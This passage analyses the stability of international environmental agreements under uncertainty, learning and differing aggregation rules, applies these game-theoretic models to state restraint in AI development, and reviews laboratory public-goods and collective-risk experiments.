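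Kolstad had already found in 2007 that learning first raises expected membership. Ulph (2004), in *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning*, found that learning lowers welfare when countries can join or leave in each period. But when membership is permanent, Ulph found that learning gives at least as much welfare as not learning, unless expected damage and uncertainty are both high. In *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements* (2011), Kolstad and Ulph drew each country's benefit independently, and not learning still gave the highest welfare in most cases.

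### Does learning always hurt?

The negative result depends on Kolstad and Ulph treating the stable coalition size as a smooth function of the benefit, although the size can only be a whole number. According to Finus and colleagues, *The effect of learning on membership and welfare in an International Environmental Agreement* (Karp, 2012) showed that once whole numbers are taken into account, neither learning nor ignorance is always better.

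Learning helps instead if the two possible benefits in the example are 0.48 and 0.21, which have the same average as before. Without learning, three countries still join and add 7.35. With learning, three join when the benefit is 0.48, because two would together value a unit at only 0.96 and wouldn't cut, and five join when it is 0.21. The three add 11.4 and the five add 5.5, an average of 8.45.

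The all-or-nothing choice matters more. Finus and Pintassilgo let countries choose how much to cut, at a cost of $q^2/2$ for $q$ units. Three countries then join whatever the benefit is, so learning the benefit can't change membership, but it does let every country cut more when cuts are worth more. With the original benefits of 0.52 and 0.17, expected welfare is about 26% higher if countries learn the benefit before they act.

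Risk aversion can also reverse the result. In the model of Finus and colleagues, cuts reduce the spread of possible outcomes, so a risk-averse country values a unit of cuts at its expected benefit plus a multiple of the standard deviation (0.175 in the first example). If the multiple is 1, countries that never learn the benefit treat it as 0.52. Only two then join, and they add an expected 4.9, less than the 6.3 from learning first. If the multiple is above about 3.7, every country cuts without a treaty, so not learning is again better. But such a country would be paying almost three times the expected benefit of its cut to reduce its risk.

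### The veil of ignorance

The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1994 that countries agree more easily before they know which of them will win or lose, because their negotiating positions harden once they know. Young took this idea, often called the veil of ignorance, from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who called it a "veil of uncertainty". The economist Richard Cooper had argued the opposite in 1989, that countries agree only after they have largely settled the uncertainty.

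Na and Shin tested the idea in 1998 with a model of three countries that know the total benefit of cuts but not their own shares. If the countries never learn their shares, all three cooperate. If they learn them before deciding whether to cooperate, at most two do.

Suppose that a unit of cuts is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to a third, and that cutting $q$ units costs each country $q^2/2$. Before the countries know their own benefits, each expects a unit to be worth 2. Under full cooperation, each cuts six units and expects a payoff of 18. A country that left would also expect 18, so all three stay if indifferent countries stay. The table shows what happens once they know their benefits.

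| Benefit per unit | Payoff if all act alone | Payoff from full cooperation | Payoff from leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |

The country with the lowest benefit now leaves. No pair is stable either, and total welfare falls from 54 to 29.

Side payments remove the effect. The country with the highest benefit can give up to 13.5 and still prefer to stay, and the country with the lowest benefit needs only 10.5. All three then cooperate, and total welfare is 54 again.

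Kolstad and Ulph objected that little can be concluded from a model with three countries. Na and Shin's model has the familiar limit of three signatories, so full cooperation is possible only because there is no fourth country. Finus and Pintassilgo therefore allowed any number of countries in their 2013 paper. If the benefits per unit are 1 to 9 and the countries don't know who has which, the outcomes are as follows.

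| When countries learn their shares | Payments | Members | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Not needed | 3 | 2,962.5 |
| Between joining and acting | Not needed | 3 | 2,920 |
| Before joining | No | 2 | 2,431 |
| Before joining | Yes | 4 | 3,505 |

When countries learn their benefits before joining but can't make payments, only the two with the highest benefits join. With payments, the best stable agreement is between the countries with benefits of 1, 2, 3 and 9, and it does better than any agreement countries form before they learn their benefits. Payments can hold more than three countries together only when there are at least nine countries overall. The four members get 900 in total, only slightly more than the 887.5 they need to stay. All these agreements fall far short of the 9,112.5 available from full cooperation.

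In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, all countries are equally ignorant. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) showed that uncertainty about who will gain can block a trade reform that benefits a country as a whole. Suppose ten regions vote on a reform. Four know that they will gain 3 each. The other six know that two of them will gain 3 and four will lose 2, but not which. Each of the six expects to lose a third of a unit on average, so the reform fails by six votes to four, although it would have benefited six regions and produced a total gain of 10. Ignorance is therefore more likely to help a treaty if no country already knows that it will win, and if each expects to gain. Some governments, such as those of low-lying islands, already know a good deal about how climate change will affect them.

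An agreement reached behind the veil also has to hold once countries learn their positions. In the three-country example, the country with the lowest benefit would gain 10.5 by leaving as soon as it learned its position, and a treaty like Kyoto would allow it to leave. The veil helps only if countries commit to staying, pay one another, or do not learn their positions for as long as the treaty matters.

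### Where the catastrophe begins

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds a threshold to the game with cost $q^2/2$. Each unit of cuts still brings every country a benefit of 1, but each country also loses *X* if total cuts fall short of the threshold.

Suppose there are 20 countries and the threshold is 600. Avoiding the catastrophe requires 30 units from each country, which is best for the group if *X* is at least 50. If the other 19 each cut 30 units, a country that cut only one would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 in ordinary benefits, but it would also bring on the catastrophe. If *X* is at least 420.5, each country therefore does its part when the others do, but not when the others do nothing, since no country can reach the threshold alone. This is a coordination problem, and a treaty only has to bring countries to the better of the two outcomes. No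 member then gains by leaving, and Barrett remarks that nature enforces the agreement.

If *X* is between 50 and 420.5, the catastrophe is worth avoiding, but each country would rather leave the cuts to others. Barrett found that no treaty could prevent the catastrophe in this example.

Uncertainty about the damage changes none of this, because risk-neutral countries use the expected value of *X*. Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. People knew the date but not how bad the failures would be.

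Uncertainty about the threshold restores the incentive to free ride. Suppose *X* is 1,000 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 500 and 700. The group would do best to cut 700 units, or 35 each, which removes the risk. But one extra unit now lowers the probability of catastrophe by only half a percentage point. Including its ordinary benefit, that unit is worth 6 to each country and 120 to all 20 together. If the others cut 35 each, a country does best to cut 6, saving 594.5 in costs and losing 174 in benefits. If all countries act alone, each cuts one unit and the catastrophe is certain.

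The table shows how large *X* must be for the group to do best by removing all risk, and for each country to do best by doing its part if the others do theirs. The figures follow from Barrett's payoffs.

| Possible location of the threshold | Best for the group if *X* is at least | No country gains by cutting less if *X* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
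| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500 to 700 | 150 | 6,800 |
| 450 to 750 | 262.5 | 10,950 |

For a threshold between 590 and 610, Barrett gives a figure of 8,703, which would mean that even slight uncertainty prevents coordination. That figure doesn't seem to follow from his formula for a country's best choice, which gives 590. If 590 is right, coordination survives slight uncertainty but fails as the range widens. Coordination is harder still if the threshold's possible locations have no definite upper limit, because countries then have no total at which the risk disappears. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg report laboratory support for the main prediction.

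Free riding doesn't always lead to catastrophe, however. When *X* is 1,000 and the threshold lies between 500 and 700, a treaty of 12 countries passes the ordinary stability test if members move first. Twelve countries find it worthwhile to remove the whole risk but 11 would not, so every member is needed. The other eight countries free-ride. When *X* is 300, no such group is stable.

### Finding out which uncertainty matters

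Researchers could separate uncertainty about the total benefit from uncertainty about its distribution by estimating each country's damage under many plausible assumptions. If the estimates for all countries rise and fall together, the total is uncertain. If the total stays about the same while countries' shares of it change, the distribution is uncertain, and side payments are the natural remedy. When the total is uncertain, researchers would also need to know whether countries can adjust their cuts as they learn, because that decided whether learning helped or hurt in the examples above.

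If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range, coordination works when a country's loss from catastrophe, divided by the width of the range, is at least the net cost of its last unit of cuts. A wider range therefore makes coordination harder, and the range for climate change looks wide. Barrett cites an estimate by Johan Rockström and colleagues that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and he thinks that much of this uncertainty can't be removed.

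Some natural systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they near a tipping point, which could serve as a warning. But this slowdown can fail to appear before a real tipping point, or appear when there isn't one. Even a correct warning comes only when the tipping point is close, and by then stopping in time would be expensive.

How governments respond to surprising research would be the best evidence of which kind of uncertainty shapes their decisions. If a study lowered the estimated damage for every country and members weakened their targets together, uncertainty about total damage would be the more likely influence. If a study left the total unchanged but moved some countries from winners to losers, and those countries then left, uncertainty about who would win or lose had been holding the treaty together. A narrower estimate of a threshold should make countries more willing to accept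 large cuts, even if the expected damage stayed the same.

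## Is AI restraint the kind of good the models describe?

Nearly all the models so far add up what each country does. A tonne of carbon dioxide cut in Chile slows warming as much as a tonne cut in Poland, so only the total matters. Other public goods combine national efforts differently, and economists call the rule that turns those efforts into the amount everyone receives an aggregation technology. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, count it among four properties that affect whether states will supply a global public good. An agreement on AI could follow any of several such rules, and the number of states that will stay in it depends on which one applies.

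### Sums, weakest links, best shots and thresholds

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the usual rule, which adds up everyone's contributions, with two others. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. Hirshleifer's example is an island ringed by dykes, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the rest is. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides, so smaller efforts add nothing.

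Hirshleifer found that people's tendency to contribute too little is weaker under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, and stronger under the best-shot rule. Someone who neglects a dyke floods his own land too, while someone who could make the best shot is tempted to wait for another person to make it. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

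Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied the same distinction to global problems. Climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions. Polio eradication depends on the weakest link, because the virus can spread again from the last country that harbours it. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful effort. A good can also have a threshold, as in the earlier example of climate catastrophe, where uncertainty about where the threshold lay made coordination harder. Todd Sandler's presentation for the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2023) lists eight rules in all, including a "weaker link", under which the smallest effort counts most but the others count too.

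### Five states

Suppose five states can each restrain AI development at a cost of 1. If each state's restraint gives every state 0.6, the ratio of cost to benefit is 1.67 and two states restrain. Those two get 0.2 each, while the other three get 1.2 each.

If everyone gets 3, but only when all five states restrain, full restraint still leaves each state with 2. A state that drops out gets nothing, so all five stay in. Nobody restraining is also stable, because a state that restrained alone would give up 1 and get nothing. The table also includes a threshold of four states and a best-shot good, such as a safety technique that any one state could develop by giving up 1.

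| Rule | Stable outcome | Total gain | Total gain if one state never takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: 0.6 to everyone for each restraint | Two restrain | 4 out of 10 | 4 |
| Threshold: 3 to everyone if at least four restrain | Four restrain, or nobody | 11 out of 11, or 0 | 11, or 0 |
| Weakest link: 3 to everyone if all five restrain | All five restrain, or nobody | 10 out of 10, or 0 | 0 |
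| Best shot: 3 to everyone if anyone acts | One acts | 14 out of 14 | 14 |

A single committed holdout destroys all the benefit under the weakest-link rule, but makes no difference under the summation rule, where three states would stay out anyway.

Doubt about the others can do the same damage. A state gains from restraint only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that all four others will also show restraint. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 76% confident in each. With ten states instead of five, it would need about 89%.

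A treaty that takes effect only when all five have joined removes that doubt. Unlike the countries cutting emissions, four states would gain nothing by going ahead without the fifth, so they have no reason to waive the clause.

The other members could also pay a holdout. Each of the four gains 2 from a full agreement, so together they can offer up to 8. Since the holdout gets 3 from the agreement itself, they can persuade it as long as its restraint costs it less than 11. But every member has the same veto, so a state that would have restrained itself without payment can also ask to be paid.

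### Agreements under the weakest-link rule

In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) add the weakest-link rule to the participation game and let countries choose how much effort to make. Each country has a level it would choose if all the others matched it. No country exceeds the level of the least willing one, because the extra effort would bring no benefit.

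If countries are identical, they all want the same level of the good and need no agreement. If they differ, an agreement can raise the level only by including the least willing country, which would then do better outside it. So no agreement that improves on countries acting alone is stable without side payments. With side payments, at least one such agreement is always stable, and it leaves every country better off.

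A 2016 working paper by Caparrós and Finus includes an example with four countries. Each country's payoff is $b(10Q - Q^2/2) - q^2/2$, where $b$ is how much it values the good, $Q$ is the smallest effort any country makes, and $q$ is its own effort. Without an agreement, all four make an effort of 8. The table gives the payoffs calculated from this formula.

| Value *b* | Effort it wants | Payoff without agreement | Payoff if all four agree, before payments | Payoff from leaving |
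|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.00 | 160.00 | 159.18 | 160.00 |
| 5 (two countries) | 8.33 | 208.00 | 208.16 | 208.33 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 448.00 | 453.06 | 450.52 |

The three less willing countries need about 1.16 in total to stay, and the most willing one can give up to 2.54, so all four can agree. But the agreement raises effort only from 8 to 8.57, and total welfare by less than 0.5%.

If one country instead has a value of 3 and the other three have a value of 7, the total is unchanged, but full cooperation would gain about three and a half times as much as before. The agreement fails because the reluctant country would need 2.30 to stay and the others could spare only 0.37 between them. Caparrós and Finus concluded that agreements hold best when most countries want a similar, modest level and one wants much more. Cooperation often gains little in these cases, so the small-coalition paradox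 can persist under the changed rule.

There is also no leakage under this rule. When members do more, outsiders do more too, up to the level they would choose for themselves.

Caparrós and Finus assumed that countries settle on the best level they will all accept. They also considered a case where large groups tend to settle for less, and where forming an agreement makes coordination easier because its members act as one. In that case, if the countries are identical, only an agreement that includes all of them is stable.

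### Which rule fits AI?

Published classifications mostly sort AI safety measures, and say less about restraint itself. The most explicit comes from Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by researchers from Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere. They suggest that different parts of AI safety follow different rules:

| Part of AI safety | Rule | Their reason |
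|---|---|---|
| Common standards for assessing safety | Sum | Developers could move to places that don't take part |
| Basic safety and monitoring wherever AI is developed or used | Weakest link | Unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone |
| Breakthroughs in proving systems correct or making them robust | Best shot | Everyone could use a solution once one group finds it |

Governments and scientists had already disagreed about what the public good is. Blomquist and colleagues compared four documents from 2024. One group of scientists emphasised safety protocols and ways of verifying them, another emphasised scientific knowledge, and a Chinese report emphasised the ability to govern AI. A UN advisory body included all of these, as well as the infrastructure for developing AI.

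The weakest-link view of restraint is strongest if a single developer could build a system that nobody can control, because no amount of caution elsewhere would make up for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, comes close to this view. It argues that a halt has to be enforced worldwide, because if only cautious developers stop, others will carry on. But it also says a coalition led by the United States and China would be enough, because the coalition could bring other developers in or suppress their work. This approach relies on coercion, which the models of voluntary agreements leave out.

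Those who think the benefit of restraint depends on its total amount can point out that danger may build gradually. Each additional developer adds to the chance of an accident, and each one that hurries gives its rivals a reason to skip tests. Even a partial slowdown would then help, and states would be tempted to free-ride on it, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects them to do with investment in safety. A literature review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found that papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, but disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable.

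### When a sum becomes a weakest link

The two views may describe the same danger at different levels. Suppose that each of the five states that keeps developing AI has a chance $p$ of causing a global catastrophe, independently of the others. If $k$ states restrain, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

$$(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

| States that restrain | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, *p* = 2% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
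|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 3.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 92.2% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 25% | 1% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the 2% column, each restraint adds about two percentage points, so the total benefit is nearly the sum of the individual restraints. If a catastrophe would cost each state 30, each restraint is worth between 0.55 and 0.60 to every state, and two states restrain. In the 90% column, the fifth restraint matters far more than the other four together, which is nearly the weakest-link rule. The 50% column resembles Sandler's weaker link. For such goods, *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) found self-enforcing arrangements that make states better off than acting separately.

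These figures assume that one developer's system fails independently of another's. If all developers use similar methods, their systems may be dangerous for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared method would cause a catastrophe whoever used it. The chance of avoiding one is then 90% while any developer continues and 100% once all have stopped. With a loss of 30, avoiding that 10% risk is worth 3 to each state, as in the weakest-link example.

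If no state restrains, the overall danger is about 10% whether the risk is shared or made up of independent 2% risks, and the loss is the same. But two states restrain when the risks are independent, while all five can when the risk is shared. An estimate of the total risk from AI therefore isn't enough to predict how many states would stay in an agreement.

The effect of a larger loss also depends on whether the risks are independent or shared. If they are independent and each state's loss from a catastrophe were 60 instead of 30, each state would stop without a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If the risk is shared, a state that stops alone doesn't reduce it, so even with a much larger loss, it's still possible that no state stops.

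### Research that others can copy

Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory's discovery could protect everyone at little extra cost. A state with enough at stake might fund the research alone. Blomquist and colleagues mention this as a reason great powers could contribute to AI safety while acting independently.

But a discovery helps only where developers use it. A few laboratories developed the polio vaccines, but eradication requires every country to use them. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, finding a safety technique would be a best-shot problem, and getting everyone to adopt it would be a weakest-link problem. Restraint could give researchers more time to find the technique, but developers would still have to adopt it.

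States may also refuse to share safety research. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. They think developers can separate some tools from capability, such as incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tests for harmful output. Research on making systems pursue intended goals, or on supervising systems that are hard for people to check, is more closely tied to capability. A state that fears its rivals might keep the results to itself, and the best shot would then protect only the country that made it.

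### When the outsider also gains power

Unlike clean air, a lead in AI might give one country power over another, and the public-good models don't account for that. Barrett also treated this kind of problem separately, covering "mutual restraint", or what states should agree not to do, in a different chapter from public goods that depend on total effort, the weakest link or the best shot.

The five-state example can include power if each state that keeps developing takes an amount *a* from each state that restrains. In the sum case, each state's restraint still brings every state 0.6. Power only moves from one state to another, so full restraint is still worth 10 in total. A group of *n* restrains if the benefit to each member, 0.6*n*, is at least its cost of 1 plus the $(5-n)a$ it loses to the outsiders.

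| Power taken from each restraining state (*a*) | Stable size | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 10 |

Surprisingly, the agreement grows as the stakes rise. If one of the five states leaves when *a* is 1.5, the other four resume development, because they would lose too much to it if they kept restraining. The state that left then gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2.

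This works only if the others notice the departure and catch up in time. If they find out too late, the state that left gets 2.4 from the others' restraint plus 4*a* in power, so it always does better by leaving. The weakest-link agreement also loses its protection, because a state that left would forfeit the 2 it gets from full restraint but gain 4*a* in power, so it would leave if *a* were more than 0.5.

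*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that states may sign safety agreements and continue development in secret, through classified programmes or private companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that restraint benefits two countries if both practise it, but exposes a country that does so alone. It adds that an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

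It applies this test to a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The computing power available to both would keep growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to pass the frozen frontier. If computing power doubled every year, a project that needed a year of computation at the start of the pause would need about eleven days at the end. Inspectors who could catch a secret project in time in 2035 might be far too slow by 2040.

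*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore examines which kind of agreement would least improve a defector's chance of winning the race. It suggests that agreements with verification would probably be more stable because verification makes it harder to build a large lead in secret, as long as the agreements reduce the danger that motivated them. An agreement that removes more of the risk of catastrophe is also more stable, since a defector gives up more safety.

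The stability of an agreement on AI depends on what governments want, and a government that values a lead over its rivals will see losing it as a harm, even if competing for that lead is bad for its people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, holds that treating AI as an adversarial race serves no country's population, and that coalitions are often the best way to address its risks.

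### What knowledge would settle the question

The choice between the sum and weakest-link models depends most on whether AI systems fail for shared reasons. Researchers could investigate this by running the same tests on systems from developers that use different training methods. If the same dangerous behaviour kept appearing, a shared cause would be more likely, and partial restraint would be worth less. If failures were specific to each developer, restraint by any of them would help. Little work has been done on this so far. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found only six papers on the broader question of whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together, which includes correlated failures.

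Researchers could find out whether speed adds to the danger by comparing how thoroughly a company tests its models just after a rival's release and at other times. If companies test less after a rival's release, even a single company slowing down would make the others somewhat safer.

The number of states able to build a dangerous system also matters. Under the weakest-link rule, each new one is another possible holdout, and cheaper training could turn a problem for two governments into one for twenty. If only a few states could build such a system, the rest could stay out of a treaty without affecting the result, but evidence that a small developer could reproduce a frontier system would strengthen the case for including everyone.

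For safety research, it is useful to measure how much a technique improves a system's general performance. An independent team could train two otherwise identical systems, one with the technique and one without, and compare them. Governments are more likely to share techniques that make little difference to performance.

Whether a secret project could give a state lasting power over the others depends on how long inspectors would take to find it and how long it would need to gain a lead that others couldn't close. Governments could test the first by hiding a simulated project in a data centre and asking inspectors to find it. The second is harder to measure, because nobody knows how large a lead in AI would have to be.

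## What laboratory experiments show

Because experimenters set the payoffs in a laboratory game, they can use theory to calculate the exact stable coalition size before anyone plays. Participants in the experiments below, mostly students, played in groups of four to ten for an hour or two and usually earned between €10 and €30. In the coalition experiments, software enforced whatever the coalition had agreed, so these experiments test whether people join, not whether they would keep their word.

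### Coalitions among ten players

*Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009) tested the small-coalition paradox with 80 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each of 20 rounds, ten players either kept their tokens or contributed them all. Each token contributed cost its owner 1 and brought every player 0.3 in half the sessions and 0.6 in the other half. Players first chose whether to join a coalition, and its members then voted on whether all of them would contribute.

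The cost ratios are 3.3 at the low return and 1.7 at the high one, so theory predicts coalitions of four and two members. The average sizes were 3.5 and 5.1, so coalitions grew when the good became more valuable, whereas theory predicts that they shrink. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from only four groups at each return. A player's net loss from contributing was 0.4 at the high return and 0.7 at the low one. Many players seem willing to bear a small loss for the group, which the model leaves out.

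The option to form a coalition also raised contributions by less than theory predicts, 7 percentage points instead of 30. Theory predicts that players without the option contribute nothing, but they contributed 41% of their tokens. Players with the option contributed 48%, while the predicted coalitions would have supplied 30% on average across the two returns.

Burger and Kolstad also ran sessions where the good had a one-in-three chance of being worthless. After joining but before contributing, players learned whether it was. Coalition size hardly changed, but contributions fell by 7%.

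In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm let players choose how much to contribute, at a cost that rose with the square of the contribution, as in the example of 100 countries. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, put them in groups of ten for ten rounds and paid them for one round drawn at random. A player earned €4.75 if everyone acted alone and contributed 5 units, and €25 if everyone contributed the ideal 50. Ten groups played under each rule below. The predicted contributions follow from the payoffs in the experiment.

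| Rule | Predicted members | Average members | Predicted contribution per player | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | – | 5 | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is jointly best for them | 3 | 3.50 | 8 | 12.1 |
| Members contribute half of that | 6 | 3.22 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Members propose amounts, and the lowest binds them all | 3 | 5.07 | 8 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part, and the lowest proposal binds them all | 10 | 10 | 50 | 22.1 |

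The standard treaty, in the second row, performed much as the pessimists predicted. Between three and four players joined on average, and the group contributed no more than without a coalition, although it did slightly better in the last five rounds.

The results in the third row are evidence against the argument that a less demanding treaty attracts more members. Halving the target should have doubled the coalition, but no more players joined. Players may not have noticed the incentive to join, since a fourth member would have gained only €0.50, and only if that round was drawn for payment.

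More players joined when members could set the target themselves after seeing how many had signed up. Members settled on 83% of the jointly best amount on average, and on less in larger coalitions. The binding minimum stayed close to what a coalition of each size can, in theory, demand without losing members. Players thus took account of the trade-off between size and ambition when they negotiated the minimum, but did not respond to it when the experimenters imposed one. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), still concludes that the results confirm the pessimistic theory, because voluntary coalitions did worse than groups in which everyone had to take part.

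Even those groups reached less than half of the ideal contribution. Proposing 50 was each player's safest choice because only the lowest proposal took effect, but one low proposal held back all ten players. Dannenberg and colleagues report that Henrik Orzen tried the same rule in 2008 with groups of four, which often reached full efficiency by the final round.

### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

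Theorists disagree about whether the remaining members would carry on after one country leaves. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave players that choice. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds, and each player received 20 points a round to keep or contribute. Players first said whether they wanted to join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation formed only if all of them approved. Its members shared the cost of 2 points.

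Each contributed point brought every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other, which gives predicted organisation sizes of three and two. The table shows what players would earn, assuming outsiders contribute nothing, and how often the volunteers approved. With no organisation and no contributions, everyone would get 20 points.

| Return per point | Volunteers | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Share approved |
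|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36.0 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44.0 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59.0 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

Groups usually rejected the organisations that are stable in theory. Of the organisations that formed, 83% included all four players when the return on the public good was low and 68% when it was high, and this share rose over the rounds. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of outsiders who free-ride, in line with the theory of inequality aversion. They also found fewer rejections when the good was more productive, which the theory predicts because groups would then give up more by rejecting an organisation.

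Volunteers lost less by refusing than the table suggests, because players contributed something even when no organisation formed. Judging by their average contributions in those rounds, they earned about 22.5 points at the low return and 33.6 at the high one. By turning down an organisation of three, each volunteer therefore gave up about 0.8 points at the low return and 4.7 at the high one, and might bring in the fourth player for the remaining rounds. A single volunteer could also block the organisation. If three volunteers each independently agreed 61% of the time, all three would agree only 23% of the time.

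The experiment therefore gives some support to Chander and Tulkens. People did give up a smaller agreement because someone had stayed out, but they sacrificed much less than the theory requires. In the example of 100 countries, the remaining 99 would have to give up 98% of their payoff.

The experiment also gives little support to the small-coalition paradox. Organisations were slightly smaller at the higher return (3.5 members against 3.8), though the difference could be chance, but they formed more often. Including rounds in which none formed, average membership rose from 1.65 to 2.1.

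### Paying to avoid a disaster

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) replaced the gradual benefit with a target. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, its members kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability announced in advance. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

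| Risk of losing everything | What each keeps if all pay €20 | Expected amount if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 |

More groups succeeded when the risk was higher, so players responded to the incentive. At a 90% risk, paying €20 each is stable for the same reason as in Barrett's example of a known threshold, but half of the groups still failed. Groups can therefore fail to reach a good outcome that nobody would want to leave if players can't be sure that the others will aim for it.

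Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, used the same game with a 50% risk and 240 students. A computer set the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, each player paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so the first three began choosing for themselves with €28 and the others with €40. In half of the groups, players could also announce how much they intended to pay, without being held to it.

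| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, probably because of the forced payments. With €34 left after three rounds, a player could expect to keep €17 by contributing nothing more or €20 by paying the rest of a fair share, whereas Milinski's players could expect €20 either way.

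In the unequal groups, the poor players had nothing to gain from paying the same as the rich from then on, since they would end up with €14, the same amount they could expect from gambling. The groups that succeeded removed this obstacle by having the rich pay more, so that rich and poor each paid about €20 over the game. In the groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 and the poor €18.17. This fits the theory that side payments help when countries differ, although here the rich helped by contributing more themselves. The effect of inequality itself is uncertain, because a gap of five successes to two in that direction would arise by chance about one time in six even if inequality made no difference.

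Later experiments complicate the finding about the rich. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated Milinski's game at a 90% risk and compared it with a version where players started with between €20 and €60. The poor carried a disproportionate share of the burden, as they did in another collective-risk game reported in *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023). *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

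### When nobody knows where the threshold is

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* tests whether uncertainty about a threshold brings back free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought gave each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost money. In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 and the loss was €15. The other versions made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200), or both. Before buying chips, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

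| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The theory predicted this pattern. With a known threshold, a player who contributed nothing would save €6 and lose more than €15. With an uncertain threshold, the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but a player who skipped the ten expensive ones would save €10 and lose only about €2 on average. When nothing was uncertain, or only the loss was, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. In theory, players should then have contributed nothing, but the most common choice was to buy the ten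 cheap chips.

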